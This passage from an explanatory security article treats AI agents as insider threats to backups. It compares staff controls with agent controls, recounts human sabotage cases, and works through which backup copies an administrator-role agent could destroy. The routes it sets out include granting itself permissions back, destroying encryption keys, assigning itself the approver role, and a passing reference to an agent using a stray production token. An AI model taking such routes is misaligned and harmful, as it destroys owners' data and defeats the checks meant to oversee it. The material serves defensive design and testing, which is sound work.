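Employers also manage insiders through vetting, supervision and the threat of punishment. Some of these practices work on any account, while others work only if the account belongs to a person.

| Practice for staff | Version for an agent | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | A role with only the permissions its task needs | Yes |
| Access review | A regular search, from the agent's own account, for everything it can read or use | Yes, but more often |
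| Quick revocation | Disable its identity and cancel every credential it could have read | Yes |
| Activity logs | Keep a record that the agent can't change | Yes |
| Vetting | Test the agent before deployment and after each change of model | In a different form |
| Deterrence and loyalty | None | No |
| Legal liability | Falls on the people and companies involved | Not to the agent |

Organisations have to review an agent's access more often than an employee's because the agent's work changes faster. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that organisations decide what agents may do by granting access at deployment, but have no way to check later whether that access is still appropriate. The forgotten role on the shop's server is the same problem, though it developed more slowly.

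#### Revoking access in time

In February 2025 Opexus, which provides software to US government agencies, fired twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during a video call. Information Age's *Double trouble* reports that the company cut off Sohaib's access during the call but left Muneeb's working. The Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026) says the brothers then deleted about 96 databases of government information over several hours. Information Age says the activity lasted 56 minutes.

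Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg story, draws on a Mandiant investigation. It reports that Muneeb deleted one agency's database and 33 others during the call. Some of the data was permanently lost, including four days of public-records requests filed with several agencies. Both brothers denied wrongdoing to Bloomberg, but a jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026.

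Revoking access should be easier with an agent than with a human administrator. The company can disable the agent's account without a meeting or any notice. An agent also has no grudge to act on when it is removed, whereas an administrator may be most dangerous when dismissed.

It is hard to know what to revoke. An agent may share an account with a person or other software, so disabling the account stops their work too. The agent may also have passed credentials to other agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka call each such hand-over a possible gap in accountability, because companies rarely record who is responsible for it. Stafford's later attempts used other people's credentials, and a company that disables an agent but leaves its tokens valid has the same weakness.

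Quickly revoking access cuts short a longer series of deletions and prevents a repeat, though it would have come too late for PocketOS. Just-in-time access, which Kurtz and Krawiecka also favour, leaves less access to revoke in an emergency.

#### Keeping the logs out of reach

Logging carries over well from human insiders to agents because cloud providers record requests from both people and software. But the person or agent under suspicion must not control the log. The Department of Justice alleges that about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb Akhter asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. A mistaken agent has no reason to cover its tracks, but it may delete old logs to free up space.

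Alerts need the same protection. Michael Thomas, who ran IT operations at the web-hosting company ClickMotive, was angry that it had fired a friend. Over a weekend he deleted 625 files of backup history, cancelled future backups and entered false contact details for colleagues in the alert system so that nobody would be told of problems. According to the federal appeals court's judgment in *United States v. Thomas* (5th Cir. 2017), the company spent more than $130,000 on repairs.

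#### Testing in place of vetting

Vetting didn't keep the Akhter brothers out of Opexus, which hired both as engineers although they had pleaded guilty to hacking charges in 2015. According to Claims Journal, officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an Opexus customer, ran their own background check before letting one brother work with its data, and warned the company. By then the brothers had worked there for about a year.

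A company can't check an AI agent's criminal record, but it can test the agent in ways it couldn't test an employee. For example, it can give the agent the same clean-up task a thousand times in a copy of its systems, with a different trap each time, and count how often the agent deletes the wrong thing. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial testing for AI agents used by governments.

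A good test result shows that the agent rarely makes those mistakes in those conditions. If it deletes a backup in one run out of a thousand and does the task twice a day, the shop would lose one about every 500 days on average. Testing can help the shop choose between agents, but the shop still needs a copy that the agent can't delete.

Employers also extend trust gradually, giving a new administrator more power after a few good months. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that does the same for agents over four levels. This is reasonable for routine work, but an agent's record applies only to one combination of model, instructions and tools. When the supplier replaces the model, the company is in effect giving the old agent's permissions to a new one with no record.

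#### Deterrence and liability

Thomas went to prison for four months and had to repay $131,391, which may deter an employee who knows about it. Writing "you will be prosecuted" in an agent's instructions might change its behaviour, but only in the way any other instruction might.

It's hard to say how much protection is lost without deterrence. The Akhters had both served prison sentences for earlier computer crimes and Sohaib still took part in the deletions, so deterrence fails with some people. But the courts see only the people it failed to stop, and many others may have been angry and done nothing.

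Thomas's appeal also matters for agents because he argued that his job gave him full access and required him to delete things, so none of the damage was "without authorization". The court disagreed, holding that permission applies to the particular act, judged by the "expected norms of intended use", and that permission to delete old files doesn't include permission to stop the backups. ClickMotive had no specific policy about deleting backups, but the court thought no reasonable employee could have believed it was allowed.

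A storage service can't apply that test because it checks only permissions. An agent can't be relied on to apply it either, so the owner has to turn the expected norms into permissions that the service will enforce.

The remaining liability falls on people. The law used against Thomas covers only intentional damage, so it probably wouldn't apply to an engineer whose agent deleted a database by mistake. Customers who lost their records could still have a contract claim against the company. The risk of such claims gives the company a reason to limit its agents, but it doesn't affect what an agent does once it has its task.

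### Counting the copies an agent could destroy

Access limits are the most useful of these practices for backups, and a worked example shows how to check whether they have any effect. Suppose the online shop has an agent that maintains its cloud systems under an administrator role. There are nine copies of the orders:

- the live database, in the production account
- seven nightly snapshots in the same account, which would survive the deletion of the database
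- one copy in a second account, made last Sunday under an irrevocable lock, with its encryption key in that account

The table lists the agent's effective permissions.

| What the agent can do | Why |
|---|---|
| Read, change and delete orders | It can reset the database administrator's password |
| Delete the database | Administrator role |
| Delete snapshots or shorten their retention | Administrator role |
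| Change its own permissions and other accounts' | Administrator role |
| Destroy the key that encrypts the database and snapshots | Administrator role |
| Add copies to the second account, but not delete them | The copying job's credential is on its server |

A copy counts as destroyed if the agent's requests alone would leave nobody able to restore it. This assumes that the agent keeps trying and that nobody cancels its request to destroy a key during the several days some providers wait before doing so. Each row of the next table includes the changes from the rows above it.

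| Permission removed | Copies the agent could destroy | Newest copy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 9 | Sunday's locked copy, up to a week old |
| Deleting snapshots or shortening their retention | 8 of 9 | Sunday's locked copy |
| Changing permissions | 8 of 9 | Sunday's locked copy |
| Destroying encryption keys | 1 of 9 | Last night's snapshot, up to a day old |
| Deleting the database | 1 of 9 | Last night's snapshot |

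Removing the agent's permission to delete snapshots achieves nothing on its own, because the agent can give itself that permission again. Removing its power to change permissions closes that route, but the agent can still destroy the encryption key and make the database and all seven snapshots unreadable. The count falls only when the agent also loses the power to destroy the key. An auditor who counted permissions would have reported progress after the first change, even though the shop was no safer against an agent that keeps trying.

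The last change doesn't lower the count, because the agent can still sign in to the database and drop its tables. It is worth making anyway, since it would stop an agent from deleting a disk by mistake. An agent that has to repair the live database can also ruin it, so the shop can't reasonably aim for a count of zero.

An agent with the original role can destroy all nine copies if the shop moves the locked copy's key to the production account, or if an engineer saves the second account's administrator login on the agent's server. In the second case, the lock would still prevent the agent from deleting the locked copy, but the agent could use the login to destroy its key.

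A second approver changes the count only if the agent can't become that approver. Suppose the shop keeps the original role but requires approval for every deletion of a snapshot or key. If the approver's role is in the production account, the agent can assign it to itself and the count stays at eight. If the approver's login is in a separate directory that the agent can't administer, the count falls to one, provided the approver reads the requests.

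### A drill with the agent's credentials

The count is accurate only if the list of permissions is complete, and the people who made the list may have forgotten a token or a role. The shop can check by building a replica of its systems with invented orders and asking a person to try to destroy every copy using only the agent's credentials.

The replica needs roles, locks, keys and automation set up like those in the real systems, but in accounts that share no credentials with them. This separation needs checking before the drill starts, because a stray production token, like the one PocketOS's agent found, could lead to real data loss.

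Whoever sets up the replica should search the agent's real workspace and make a harmless equivalent of every credential found there. The locks should have short retention periods, so that the shop doesn't pay to store invented data for months. The drill should start after any grace period on the locks has ended, or the tester will remove them.

The tester should be a person because an agent might refuse the task or give up early, which would show how one model behaved that day but leave the permissions untested. The tester gets the agent's files and accounts, but no personal login and no phone for second factors. If the system blocks an attempt, the tester looks for another way, such as changing a role, editing the pipeline's code or destroying a key.

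If the organisation relies on a second approver, the tester should also send that person a deletion request without warning, giving an ordinary reason such as saving money. An approver who knows about the drill will read the request more carefully than usual.

The shop then compares the result with its count. If the table predicted one lost copy and the tester destroyed eight, the list is missing a permission. The drill is worth repeating whenever the agent gets a new role or the shop changes its pipeline or moves a key.

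Finally, a second person, using only accounts the agent can't reach, tries to restore the remaining data to a clean system and times the restore. The shop passes if that person can open last Sunday's orders.
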